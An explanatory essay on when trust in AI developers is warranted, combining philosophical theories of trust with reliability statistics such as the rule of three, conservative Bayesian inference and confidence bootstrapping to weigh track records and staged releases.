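# How Warranted Trust in AI Developers Is Built Through Track Record and Staged Deployment

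## What it means to trust an AI developer, and when that trust is warranted

Trust in an AI developer is warranted when it rests on good evidence and the developer deserves it. AI developers are the companies that train and release the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. People outside these companies use the models, build businesses on them and live with their effects, but they have to depend on the companies' conduct while seeing little of how they make and test the models.

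A common proposal is that trust in AI developers should grow as it does between neighbours or trading partners, through a track record, meaning the known history of what others relied on a developer to do and what it did. Staged release is one way to build such a record deliberately. The developer gives access to a model in steps, each depending on the results of the last. Whether a good record can support trust depends partly on what trust is. Moral philosophers wrote little about that question before the 1980s and have disagreed about it since.

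Trust in AI developers is low. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 percent of US adults said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21 percent had some, and 3 percent had a lot. Eighty-six percent would require the companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons also view AI firms negatively, though tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. These polls measure how much people trust developers but not how much trust developers deserve, and an increase in trust would be bad if the current distrust is warranted.

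### Reliance and trust

Trust is reliance that leaves one open to betrayal and not only to disappointment. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform, whatever its motives, if it has any. One can do this and still have doubts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* uses an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley to mark the boundary between trust and mere reliance, which most philosophers accept. Someone who puts a vase on a shelf relies on the shelf. If the shelf gives way, they may reasonably be disappointed, but it would be absurd to feel betrayed, as they could by a friend who lied to them.

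People can rely on someone without trusting them. In *Trust and Antitrust*, a 1986 article that shaped much of the later debate, the philosopher Annette Baier gives the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never undertaken to tell them the time. Those who trust, in her words, "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Baier also describes a shopkeeper whose customers may rely on his concern for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves. They may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least, she adds, as long as this want does not get in the way of his profits. The same distinction applies to AI developers. A firm that counts on a developer to keep its service running because outages cost the developer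 money is relying on it. If the firm would feel wronged on learning that the developer had hidden a bad safety test, it was also trusting the developer.

Most accounts therefore treat trust as reliance plus some "extra factor", a formula that Durán and Pozzi (2025) adopt in their survey of the field, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*. Joshua Kelsall disagrees, arguing that trust is not a form of reliance at all. There is much less agreement about what the extra factor is.

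Baier holds that to trust people is to depend on their goodwill toward oneself. Karen Jones, in early work, added that they must be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. Critics reply that people often trust strangers without supposing that the strangers wish them well. Relying on goodwill is also not enough for trust, since a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Jones later gave the theory up because she had come to think that "goodwill" was either too narrow, if it meant friendly feeling, or so broad that it covered any positive motive. It is hard even to picture a company having goodwill in the narrow sense.

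Russell Hardin bases trustworthiness on self-interest rather than goodwill. On his "encapsulated interest" account, trustworthy people take the other person's interests into their own because they want to keep the relationship going. *Trusting What Ought to Happen* quotes an example from Hawley: I trust you with my vase because you want to stay on good terms with me, which gives you an interest in looking after it. The account fits much of commerce, but Carolyn McLeod's *Trust*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents a counterexample. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He serves enough of their interests to keep them, but ignores the one they do not know he is violating. Hardin would have to call him trustworthy, though the women would not if they knew. A wish to preserve a relationship protects the interests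 whose neglect the other party would notice, and users of an AI model notice little of what happens inside the company that made it.

On Hawley's own account, which leaves out motives, to trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. Suppose a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work and someone else eats the leftovers. If there are none one day, nobody has cause for complaint. But if the two have started eating together and the colleague has described what she will bring tomorrow, she owes an apology if she brings nothing. This account suits developers better than the rival theories do, because developers make many of their commitments in writing, and outsiders can compare these with the developers' conduct without guessing at motives. But Andrew Kirton describes a navy veteran who, after his ship sank, struggled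 in the water while the officers sat in lifeboats. The rescuers were under orders to save officers first, and they did. They kept their commitment, and the veteran still felt betrayed. This weakness in the account matters for developers, because a company that writes its own commitments can likewise keep every one of them and still fail people on a matter it never wrote down.

These theories come from thinking about individuals, and whether a company can be a proper object of trust is disputed. Jones counted firms among the things that have wills, while Hawley, according to Bennett's *Trusting groups* (2023), was sceptical about trust in groups.

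### When trust is warranted

McLeod's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three things people may mean when they call trust warranted. Trust is plausible when the conditions for it exist, which they do not between parties who feel only antagonism. It is justified when it is rational, for instance because good evidence supports it, and this reduces the danger of trusting. It is well-grounded when the trusted party really is trustworthy, and only then is the danger removed.

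Trust can be justified and still misplaced. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, give the example of someone who trusts another party after studying reports of its performance, when the reports are forgeries that greatly overstate it. This person reasoned well but reached a false conclusion. Trust can also be well placed by luck. A customer who picks a developer because she likes its logo may happen to pick an honest and able one, but she has no good reason for her trust and would have trusted a fraud with the same logo.

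Durán and Pozzi add the real case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification before a court found her guilty of fraud. Her patients very likely took her for a competent professional, and one can hardly blame them. Durán and Pozzi attribute the mistake to missing information, since patients who had known that she never went to medical school would have thought differently. The length of time matters for anyone who hopes to build trust on experience, because two decades of dealings with patients did not reveal that she was unqualified.

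Fully warranted trust is both justified, meaning that the evidence supports it, and well-grounded, meaning that the developer is in fact trustworthy. Outsiders can work directly only on the justification, because they cannot check whether a developer is trustworthy independently of their evidence. The most they can do is ask for evidence that would have looked different if the developer were untrustworthy. Until they have that evidence, they do not have to either trust or distrust the developer. Distrust is more than the absence of trust, so a person can do neither, which seems the right attitude toward a company with no history.

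Philosophers have defended trust by pointing to its benefits as well as to evidence. It may be reasonable to trust an emergency doctor because doing so keeps one calm. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting trouble, in the hope that being trusted will make the child more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. Pamela Hieronymi holds that the usefulness of trusting people is no reason to believe them trustworthy, so therapeutic trust is not full trust. Victoria McGeer replies that if people tend to live up to the trust others place in them, their likely response is itself a reason to expect good conduct. Even if McGeer is right about teenagers, the example applies poorly to AI developers, because the parents risk their own car, while someone who extends therapeutic trust to a developer may be risking a great deal that belongs to other people.

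When the stakes are high, the demand for evidence is hard to avoid, and Hardin gives the plainest description of how evidence supports trust. In his account, a rational truster makes a rough estimate of how likely the other party is to be trustworthy under given conditions, then updates it with new evidence. That evidence can come from generalising from past experience, or from knowing that social constraints will keep the other party in line. Baier and others object that real trust rests on too many subtle cues for anyone to list. That is probably true of trust between friends, but a regulator or a hospital that hands something important to a developer should be able to say why.

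### Who trusts developers, and to do what

"Do you trust OpenAI?" is an incomplete question. Trust is generally a three-place relation, which Hardin expresses as "A trusts B to do X." One may trust a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after one's daughter. Baier prefers to say that A trusts B with some valued thing C, and she points out that B can fail by doing too much. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has been untrustworthy as a babysitter, even if he meant well.

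Several different groups stand in the place of A:

- Users trust a developer to guard what they type, to be candid about what the product cannot do, and not to tilt its answers against them.
- Business customers trust it to keep the service available, to keep their data secure, and to supply a model that performs as described.
- Governments trust it to report truthfully what its models can do and what its safety tests found, and to keep the promises it has made to them.
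- The public, including people who have never opened a chatbot, trusts it (or has no choice but to rely on it) not to build or release something dangerous. They have no subscription to cancel.

Surveys show that trust in AI and trust in its developers can differ. *Conditional Values* (2026) warns against treating trust in a system's competence, in technology companies and in government regulators as interchangeable. According to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026), people trust schools and healthcare providers that use AI more than the commercial companies that develop it. Forty percent of Danes are comfortable with AI recommendations in job applications and customer service, but only 15 percent are in law and the handling of public cases. The same paper cites a cross-national analysis of KPMG and Melbourne data, in which the strongest predictor of trust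 in AI was confidence in the organisations that develop it and in the adequacy of its regulation. Trust in developers therefore seems to affect trust in their products, but it does not determine whether people trust AI for every use.

What a developer is trusted to do matters even more than who is trusting it, because evidence about one task may be of little use for judging another. An outsider might trust a developer to ship a product that works, or to stop a dangerous training run, which means halting the long and very expensive computation that produces a new model when there are signs that the model will be hazardous. Customers test the product every day, its failures show quickly, and the developer earns money by avoiding them. Reasons to stop a training run arise seldom, if at all. A developer that stops one loses money and perhaps its lead over a competitor, and outsiders may never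 learn that there was a reason to stop. A company could have years of excellent launches without ever having to give up something large for the sake of safety. Those launches would show that it can build software, but they would be almost no evidence of what it would do with a dangerous model halfway through training.

### What makes a developer trustworthy

Trustworthiness is the competence and commitment that make a party worth trusting in a given matter. Baltes and colleagues explain that the standard model in psychology divides it slightly differently, into ability, benevolence and integrity. A developer's competence includes the ability to assess its models as well as build them. A company may sincerely intend never to release a dangerous model, but nobody should trust it to keep that promise if it can't tell whether a model is dangerous. Commitment is the willingness to do what others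 are relying on the developer to do, even when it becomes inconvenient.

Outsiders can observe neither directly, so a trustworthy developer must also tell people honestly what they can rely on it for and where its abilities end. This assurance is the easiest part to imitate. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification because a company's internal work on responsible AI cannot by itself be a reliable signal to those deciding whether to adopt or regulate a system. Consumers, investors, buyers and regulators cannot tell a company that merely claims responsibility from one that could prove it. For high-stakes uses, the paper also calls for evidence that a system does some good, beyond avoiding harm.

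The fullest treatment of AI assistants in these terms is *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (2024), by Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind or Google Research. They consider assistants that plan and act for a user over many steps, for example by organising a birthday party and paying for the venue. They argue that such a user trusts both the assistant and its developer, and can ask whether each is competent and whether each is aligned, meaning that it fits the user's values and interests. An assistant deserves trust if it has the capabilities to do what it is supposed to do and is aligned with the user. For that to be possible, the developer needs the competence to build those capabilities and the competence, motives and commitments to build an aligned assistant, so good motives cannot make up for a lack of competence.

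Two of their examples show different ways trust can be misplaced. In one, a developer trains a medical assistant on posts from a Reddit forum where laypeople discuss their illnesses, and the assistant gives convincing but unsafe advice. The developer meant no harm but did its job badly. In the other, a user believes that her assistant books holidays to suit her tastes, when the developer designed it to favour certain airlines and hotels in return for payment. The assistant works as the developer intended, but the developer's aims are misaligned with hers. Ten pleasant holidays would give the assistant an excellent track record without revealing this bias to her.

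Manzini and colleagues want users to have evidence at three levels.

To design a trustworthy assistant, developers should do safety and alignment research, evaluate the assistant throughout development, and monitor it after release. They should also study how people interact with it, since a friendly manner can lead people to trust it more than its abilities justify. Design work is not enough, because large models can behave in ways their developers didn't expect, and nobody can foresee every use of an assistant until a large number of people have it.

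Developer practices that can support trust include published principles, internal review bodies, an adequately funded public framework for finding and reducing risks, and testing teams independent of the people building the model. The developer's claims should be precise enough that someone could show them to be false. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that these practices have limits as grounds for trust, because companies have commercial aims that may conflict with users' interests, they have some legitimate secrets, and the field lacks settled standards. They also cite earlier critics who observed that a company can improve its reputation immediately by signing up to a commitment, but often faces few concrete consequences for breaking it.

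Third parties, including regulators, standards bodies, auditors and civil society groups, should check that the developer's own monitoring is sound, hold the developer to account, and give users a way to seek redress. This is harder when several firms contribute to a single assistant. The company that trained the underlying model cannot anticipate every application, and the company that built the application may have no access to the model, so it is unclear whom to blame when something goes wrong.

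The authors treat all this evidence as a signal of trustworthiness but not proof, and they argue that the more of it there is, the less trust is needed. Whether checking is compatible with trust at all is a separate dispute. They also use "justified" in a weak sense, meaning that good evidence makes it reasonable to trust a developer but does not make it unreasonable to withhold trust. They ran no experiments, wrote before highly capable assistants of this kind existed, and called their analysis speculative. They also work for a developer, so their insistence on outside governance carries more weight than their list of good internal practices.

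### The argument from a good record

Manzini and colleagues sort the evidence by kind but do not say how much another year of good conduct should add to it. The case for relying on a track record depends on the answer. That case, premise by premise, is as follows.

1. Outsiders have relied on the developer repeatedly to do some particular thing.
2. The developer did not betray that reliance.
3. A developer's past conduct predicts its future conduct.
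4. Future reliance will be of the same kind as past reliance.
5. Therefore outsiders are warranted in trusting the developer more than they did before.

The argument is inductive, so true premises would make the conclusion more probable without guaranteeing it. How much more probable depends on how many occasions there were and what they were like. The first premise supports the conclusion only once someone specifies X, as the training run shows. The second premise is about what happened, but outsiders usually know only that no betrayal has come to light. Alemi's patients could have sincerely affirmed both premises for twenty years.

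The third premise is a general form of Hardin's updating, and there are two different reasons to believe it. Good conduct may come from something lasting in the company, such as its staff, habits or rules. Or it may come from circumstances that happened to reward good conduct, in which case the prediction holds only as long as those circumstances last. The fourth premise is harder to defend whenever the developer's next model can do things the last one could not.

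There is also a gap between the premises, which concern reliance, and the conclusion, which concerns trust. A record of performance is what we would check before relying even on a shelf. On Hawley's account the gap is narrow, because trustworthiness consists in keeping commitments. A company that has kept its commitments has already done that, and we need only expect it to continue. On Baier's account the gap is much wider, because motives matter too, and in ordinary years a shopkeeper who guards his shelves for profit will have exactly the same record as one who cares whether his customers live.

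## How much a record without failures proves

A shopkeeper's clean record of twenty years should count for more than a clean record of one year, even if it leaves the shopkeeper's motives in doubt. We can use statistics to calculate how much more if we ignore motives for now and treat each occasion of reliance as a trial that succeeds or fails. Engineers have studied such records for decades because someone has to decide whether to rely on a reactor's protection system or a driverless car before it has had much time to fail. Their methods deal with machines, so applying them to AI developers is an analogy, and it fits poorly in places.

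### Two simple estimates

Suppose that every trial has the same unknown chance p of failing, and that no outcome influences another. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean run would be surprising if p were large. To find out how large p could reasonably be, one looks for the value at which the run would have had only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

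p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. After n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a thousand such trials, the bound is about 0.3 percent, or one failure in 333.

This bound means that if the true failure rate were above 0.3 percent, a run of 1,000 successes would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that this is different from a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 0.3 percent. Calculating a probability for the rate itself requires Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior (the probabilities someone assigns to possible rates before seeing the record) and updates it with the evidence.

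The simplest prior treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of n successes in a row is then the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all values of p, which comes to 1/(n + 1). For n + m successes it is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the chance of the longer run by the chance of the shorter one gives the probability that the next m trials will be clean, given that the first n were:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

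After 1,000 trials without a failure, the chance that the next 100 also pass without one is 1,001/1,101, or 91 percent. For the next 1,000, the chance is 1,001/2,001, or about 50 percent. This is compatible with the record limiting the failure rate to 0.3 percent, since at that rate another 1,000 trials would bring three failures on average. A clean record can therefore justify a small increase in reliance of the same kind much more easily than a large one.

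The uniform prior is convenient but hard to believe. It implies a 50% chance, before any testing, that the system fails more than half the time, and nobody would release a product they thought was that unreliable. It also assigns zero probability to the system never failing, so the predicted chance of operating without failure approaches zero as the future period gets longer.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

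When the record contains no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the choice of prior, and hardly anyone can justify a probability for every possible failure rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only the few beliefs she can defend. She then finds, among all the priors that fit those beliefs, the one that gives the lowest confidence after seeing the record, so her confidence should be at least that high whatever else she believes.

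Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, need a single number from the assessor: the probability P that the system will never fail in the way that matters. Say P is 0.5. The other half of her belief covers failure rates above zero, and she does not have to say how it spreads over them. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that the least favourable arrangement puts all of it on one rate, q. A faultless system always succeeds, and a faulty one survives n trials with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of the clean record is

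P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ

The chance of the clean record followed by m more clean trials is

P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ

Dividing this by the chance of the clean record gives R, the assessor's confidence in the next m trials. The next step is to find the q that makes R as low as possible. It lies somewhere between the extremes, because the record all but rules out a very high q, with which the system would almost certainly have failed already, and a system with a very low q will probably get through the next m trials too.

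Suppose the next period brings as much exposure as the whole past, so that m = n. Let x stand for (1 − q)ⁿ, the chance that a faulty system would have survived this long. With P at 0.5, the halves cancel:

R = (1 + x²)/(1 + x)

Setting the derivative to zero gives x² + 2x − 1 = 0, so x = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Then R = 2√2 − 2, or about 0.83. The assessor can therefore be at least about 83 percent confident that the system will run without failure for another period of the same length as its whole record. If the record is 1,000 trials long, the worst case is a system that fails about once in 1,100 trials. Such a system had a 41 percent chance of completing those 1,000 trials without a failure, and it is more likely than not to fail at least once in the next 1,000.

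For a period only a tenth as long as the past, the same steps give

R = (1 + x^1.1)/(1 + x)

which is lowest when x is about 0.296. Confidence is then at least 97 percent.

Both results depend on the ratio of future to past exposure, not on the absolute number of trials, so ten clean trials support the next ten exactly as well as 1,000 support the next 1,000. The assessor's prior belief also matters a great deal. When m = n, an assessor with prior confidence P ends with a confidence of at least 2√P/(1 + √P). After the same record, an assessor who starts at 0.9 ends with at least 97 percent confidence, while one who starts at 0.1 is guaranteed only 48 percent.

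Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that a prior can be cautious for one question and too optimistic for another. In the example, the worst-case prior gives a 71 percent probability that the system is faultless after the clean record, but this is not a cautious estimate. If the half of the assessor's belief that allows for faults were concentrated on extremely low failure rates, a faulty system would be almost as likely as a perfect one to produce the same record, and the probability would stay near 50 percent.

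The assessor has to get P from somewhere other than the record: from how carefully engineers built the system, for instance, or how similar systems have fared. Such judgements can be badly wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima. In a 2025 workshop talk, Strigini (2025) showed how a small doubt about a safety analysis can swamp its conclusion. Suppose engineers have calculated a risk of one accident in ten million missions, but there is a 10 percent chance that the analysis is wrong and the real risk is one in a hundred. The overall risk is then

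0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

or about one in a thousand, nearly all of it due to the doubt. A clean record is useful here, because a system with a one in a hundred risk will soon give itself away.

### Confidence bootstrapping

People who introduce a risky new system usually start small and expand if nothing bad happens. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, call this confidence bootstrapping. A little confidence justifies a little operation, and if that goes well, confidence grows and justifies more. They use the conservative method to calculate how large each expansion can be. A decision maker sets the highest chance of a mishap she will accept, and the calculation gives a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation for which the risk stays within that limit.

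This table gives their figures for the prior confidence each step requires. The columns show how confident the decision maker wants to be that a future period will have no failures. The entries show the probability that, before the record begins, she must assign to the system being faultless.

| Future exposure compared with the past | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
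| One fifth | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Equal | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Five times | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| A hundred times | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The record contributes almost nothing in the bottom row, where the future is a hundred times as long as the past. Reaching 95 percent confidence there requires about 95 percent confidence at the start. The top row is more encouraging, since 50 percent confidence at the start is enough to reach 95 percent for a short extension.

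The paper's main example is a fleet of autonomous vehicles whose horizon is five times its past operation. If the fleet stays the same size, two months without failures are enough to cover the remaining ten months of a one-year pilot. A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner. When a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, total operation rises with the square of time, so it reaches six times its past level (the past plus the horizon) when the elapsed time has grown by a factor of √6, or about 2.45. One year without failures therefore covers only about another year and a half. If production quadruples after five years, the horizon drops from 7.2 years to 4.5.

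Gradual growth makes these drops smaller. In another example, a pilot with five vehicles runs for two years before mass production starts. Adding ten vehicles a month from the start of production cuts the horizon to 10 months, but adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps it above 15 months. The method works less well when the fleet doubles at regular intervals, because the horizon then never lengthens. A horizon set at five times past operation always covers about 2.6 doublings, whether the clean record is one year long or ten.

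Small steps limit how much people expose to the system before the next decision, but they do not by themselves make the whole expansion safer. The uniform prior shows why. After 1,000 clean trials, a developer that plans 1,000 more could split them into ten steps of 100. The first step has a 91 percent chance of being clean and the last, if all goes well until then, has 95 percent. Each looks fairly safe. But the chance that all ten are clean is

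(1,001/1,101) × (1,101/1,201) × … × (1,901/2,001) = 1,001/2,001

which is the same 50 percent as for a single leap. The benefit of small steps comes from stopping or repairing the system when something goes wrong, so that a failure in the third step spares everyone who would have joined in the fourth. It depends on someone noticing the failure in time, and on the failure being small enough to recover from. Whether AI developers' staged releases meet those conditions is a matter of how they run them.

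The method also stops working after a single failure, because it relies on the possibility that the system never fails. Bishop and colleagues think it is reasonable to lose all confidence if the failure comes early. If a car should have less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is a very strong warning. Later, losing all confidence is too harsh, because even an acceptably safe car will have an accident eventually. A car that exactly meets the target has about a 10 percent chance of one within its first 10 million kilometres. Bishop and colleagues left the period after the first few accidents, but before there are enough for ordinary statistics, to later research.

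### Rare catastrophes

A record without failures works best as evidence for modest claims. For a vehicle in a restricted industrial setting that may fail once in 1,000 miles, Zhao and colleagues found that fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure would be enough, given strong prior confidence. A very low acceptable failure rate requires a much longer record. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving car is no worse takes 275 million miles without a death, by the rule of three (3 divided by the failure rate). Strigini (2021) calculates that 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

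Prior knowledge can shorten or lengthen the test. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor who is already 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs only 69 million clean miles, while one who is 10 percent confident needs 476 million. Even 69 million miles is a lot of driving to do before deciding whether the car should be on the road. *CUBICS* (2026), a recent proposal for estimating the safety of machine-learning components, still treats proof by mileage alone as impractical for rare catastrophes.

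Aviation has a more severe version of this problem. US and European rules require the chance of a catastrophic failure to be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, testing for that would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western regulators accept evidence of good development practices for software instead of a statistical demonstration. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both good practice and independent checks, including statistical tests, but the systems it reviews usually have other layers of protection behind them, so each one does not need such extreme reliability.

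### Trials that resemble one another

The formulas so far assume that trials are independent. If 1,000 trials come in ten batches, and everything in a batch succeeds or fails together, the record is equivalent to only ten independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.3 percent to 26 percent.

An assessor seldom knows whether trials are independent, and even slight doubt about this can greatly weaken what she can conclude from a record without failures. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the conservative method to allow for failures that cluster together. In one of their cases, a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure, but the assessor does not think it could be perfect. If she is certain that the tests are independent, she can be 99 percent confident that the failure rate is below 4.7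 in 100,000. If she gives just a 0.35 percent chance that outcomes are positively correlated, the 99 percent bound rises to one in ten, about 2,000 times as high.

More successes can make an assessor less confident that a system is reliable. At first, each clean test supports the view that it is. But even a system with a very low failure rate should fail eventually, so an extremely long clean run starts to look suspicious. Perhaps the tests were all easy in the same way, or the procedure for spotting failures doesn't work. Either problem would produce an endless clean run, so past a certain point each further success supports these explanations more than it supports reliability. Salako and Zhao conclude that testing can be futile unless the assessor has other evidence to rule out such problems.

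Two things soften this result. First, if the system might be perfect, perfection would also explain the endless run, so confidence keeps rising, though only up to a ceiling. With even odds on perfection and a 5 percent chance of correlated trials, the ceiling is about 91 percent. Second, a few failures may help in the long run. A failure among many successes shows that the tests were not all easy and that somebody could notice when one went wrong. Confidence can then climb toward certainty, although each failure greatly increases the number of successes needed.

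### After a change

A record is evidence about a particular system in a particular setting. Testing a car in summer reveals little about how it handles ice. Software updates and new markets also make the old record less informative, but discarding it each time would waste a lot of evidence.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of an old version's record carries over to a new one. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million clean miles, enough to show that it is as safe as a human driver if the assessor already had strong confidence in it. If she is certain that the new version is no worse, the whole record carries over and the new version needs no further testing. If she is 99 percent confident, the new version must drive 19 million clean miles of its own. If she is 80 percent confident, it must drive 170 million, far more than the old version did. The new version needs more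 miles because she had strong independent grounds for thinking the old one safe but trusts the new one only because it resembles the old one, and the old record can't make up for a one in five chance that the new version is worse.

A change of setting alone can reduce the value of a record nearly as much. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. Hazardous situations make up 14 percent of the winter scenarios and 9 percent of the summer ones, which is a reason to expect summer to be easier, and the assessor is 90 percent confident that it is no worse. Even so, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. Adding them to 200 clean summer scenarios raises confidence that the car meets its target from 84 to 90 percent, and further winter driving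 adds very little. The example assumes that the car itself stays the same, and the paper leaves software updates to later work.

For systems that change often, Bishop and colleagues suggest showing convincingly that each update leaves the system at least as safe as before. One could then count the old record as the new version's, and any error would only underestimate its safety. They warn that this is hard with machine learning, where attempts to remove a defect may make the failure rate go up and down without lasting improvement.

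### What counts as a trial for an AI developer

Applying this to an AI developer requires deciding what counts as a trial. If every answer to a user counts, a large developer has so many trials that 3/n is tiny. Such a record is good evidence of how often the product fails in ways users notice, but not of whether the company would stop a dangerous training run.

If each release of a new model counts as a trial, a developer has few trials. Suppose a developer has released 20 models without a catastrophe. The rule of three is slightly off at n = 20, and the exact 95 percent upper bound on the chance of catastrophe per release is 14 percent. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next release causes a catastrophe is 1/22, or about 5 percent. A risk that high would be appalling, but most of the figure comes from the prior, and 20 releases are too few to bring it down very far. It would therefore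 be wrong to accuse the developer of running that risk, though the record doesn't rule it out either.

Many of the 20 releases may not count as trials. A model that cannot help anyone build a biological weapon cannot cause harm in that way, however careless its developer is. If only two of the models were capable enough to cause a catastrophe, n is 2 and the upper bound is 78 percent. The releases without failures that matter most for judging future danger are those of the most capable models, which are the newest and fewest.

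Releases by one company are also far from independent. The same people may work on one model after another, using much the same methods and safety tests. If those tests miss a certain kind of failure, they will miss it in every model, and 20 clean releases may provide little more information than one. Salako and Zhao describe this situation, in which a long run of successes is about as consistent with a faulty check as with a reliable system.

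A failure record also depends on who counts the failures, and for most of what happens inside an AI company, the company itself does the counting. Bishop and colleagues note that safety engineers would like to count every failure that could have caused an accident, but may have to count only serious accidents because those are the ones people report. An outsider who follows the news about a developer has even less information. If only one failure in ten becomes known, then 1,000 trials with no known failure put an upper limit of 0.3 percent on the rate of known failures and 3 percent on the rate of all failures. This correction requires knowing what share of failures stays hidden, which outsiders usually don't know.

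How much detail the record keeps also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. As long as the monitor doesn't fail, a log that only marks each trial as a success or a failure is as good as one that also records the type of failure. After a single failure, the two logs lead to very different conclusions. An assessor who ignores the type of failure may conclude that a manageable number of trials without failure would restore her confidence in the monitor. Taking the type into account can raise that number about a thousandfold, and under weaker prior assumptions no number is enough. Similarly, an AI developer that reports only a total of "safety incidents", without separating rude answers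 from concealed test results, could leave outsiders too optimistic even if the total is accurate.

Each new model changes both the system and its setting, because people put more capable models to new uses. In the 2026 winter and summer example, only the setting changed, and for the better, yet the old record still lost most of its weight as evidence. With a new AI model, there is often good reason to expect a change for the worse, since it can do harm that its predecessor could not. The company's staff, rules and habits do carry over, so a record of 20 releases is better evidence about them than about the next model, although a developer may act differently with one model than with another.

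The formulas also assume that the chance of failure stays the same from one trial to the next. This is often close enough to true for a machine that nobody alters. A car's braking software works no better because a regulator is watching or because the manufacturer is about to ask for permission to sell more cars, but a company may well behave better for those reasons. Its failure rate would then be higher when nobody is watching or once it has permission, however many trials it had completed without a failure.

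## Why a developer may behave well only while it pays

An AI developer with a good record may have behaved well because of the kind of company it is, or because it had more to lose than to gain from misconduct.

*Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) surveys economic models of two ways a track record can support trust. In some models, everybody knows that a firm is self-interested, and the firm behaves well to protect its record because customers would leave after a lapse. In others, customers do not know whether the firm is principled or opportunistic, and they learn more about this from each result.

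### What good conduct reveals

How far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind depends on its likelihood ratio. This is how much more probable the evidence is if the developer is trustworthy than if it is not. The rule for updating is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose that a trustworthy developer always behaves well, and that an untrustworthy one behaves well 95 percent of the time when little is at stake. Each good outcome then multiplies the odds that the developer is trustworthy by 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and twenty of them multiply the odds by about 2.8. Now suppose that the untrustworthy developer behaves well only half the time when a lot is at stake. Each good outcome then doubles the odds, and two of them multiply the odds by 4. An outsider who began with even odds would be 74 percent confident after the twenty low-stakes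 outcomes and 80 percent confident after the two high-stakes ones.

Even this overstates the evidence from easy cases, because it treats them as independent. The 95 percent could instead mean that 95 in 100 untrustworthy developers always behave well when little is at stake, while the other five never do. Twenty good outcomes would then be no stronger evidence than one, and the odds would rise by a factor of only 1.05. Real companies are probably closer to this case, because an opportunist that sees the advantage of behaving well in one small matter will usually see it in the next.

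By the same arithmetic, sacrifices are stronger evidence of trustworthiness than easy compliance. If a trustworthy developer is sure to do something, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the chance that an untrustworthy one would do it too. Almost any company will publish a statement of principles because it is easy, so the statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A costly signal is conduct that an untrustworthy party would find too expensive to imitate. If only one untrustworthy developer in ten would give up a profitable launch because of a safety worry, giving one up multiplies the odds that a developer is trustworthy by ten.

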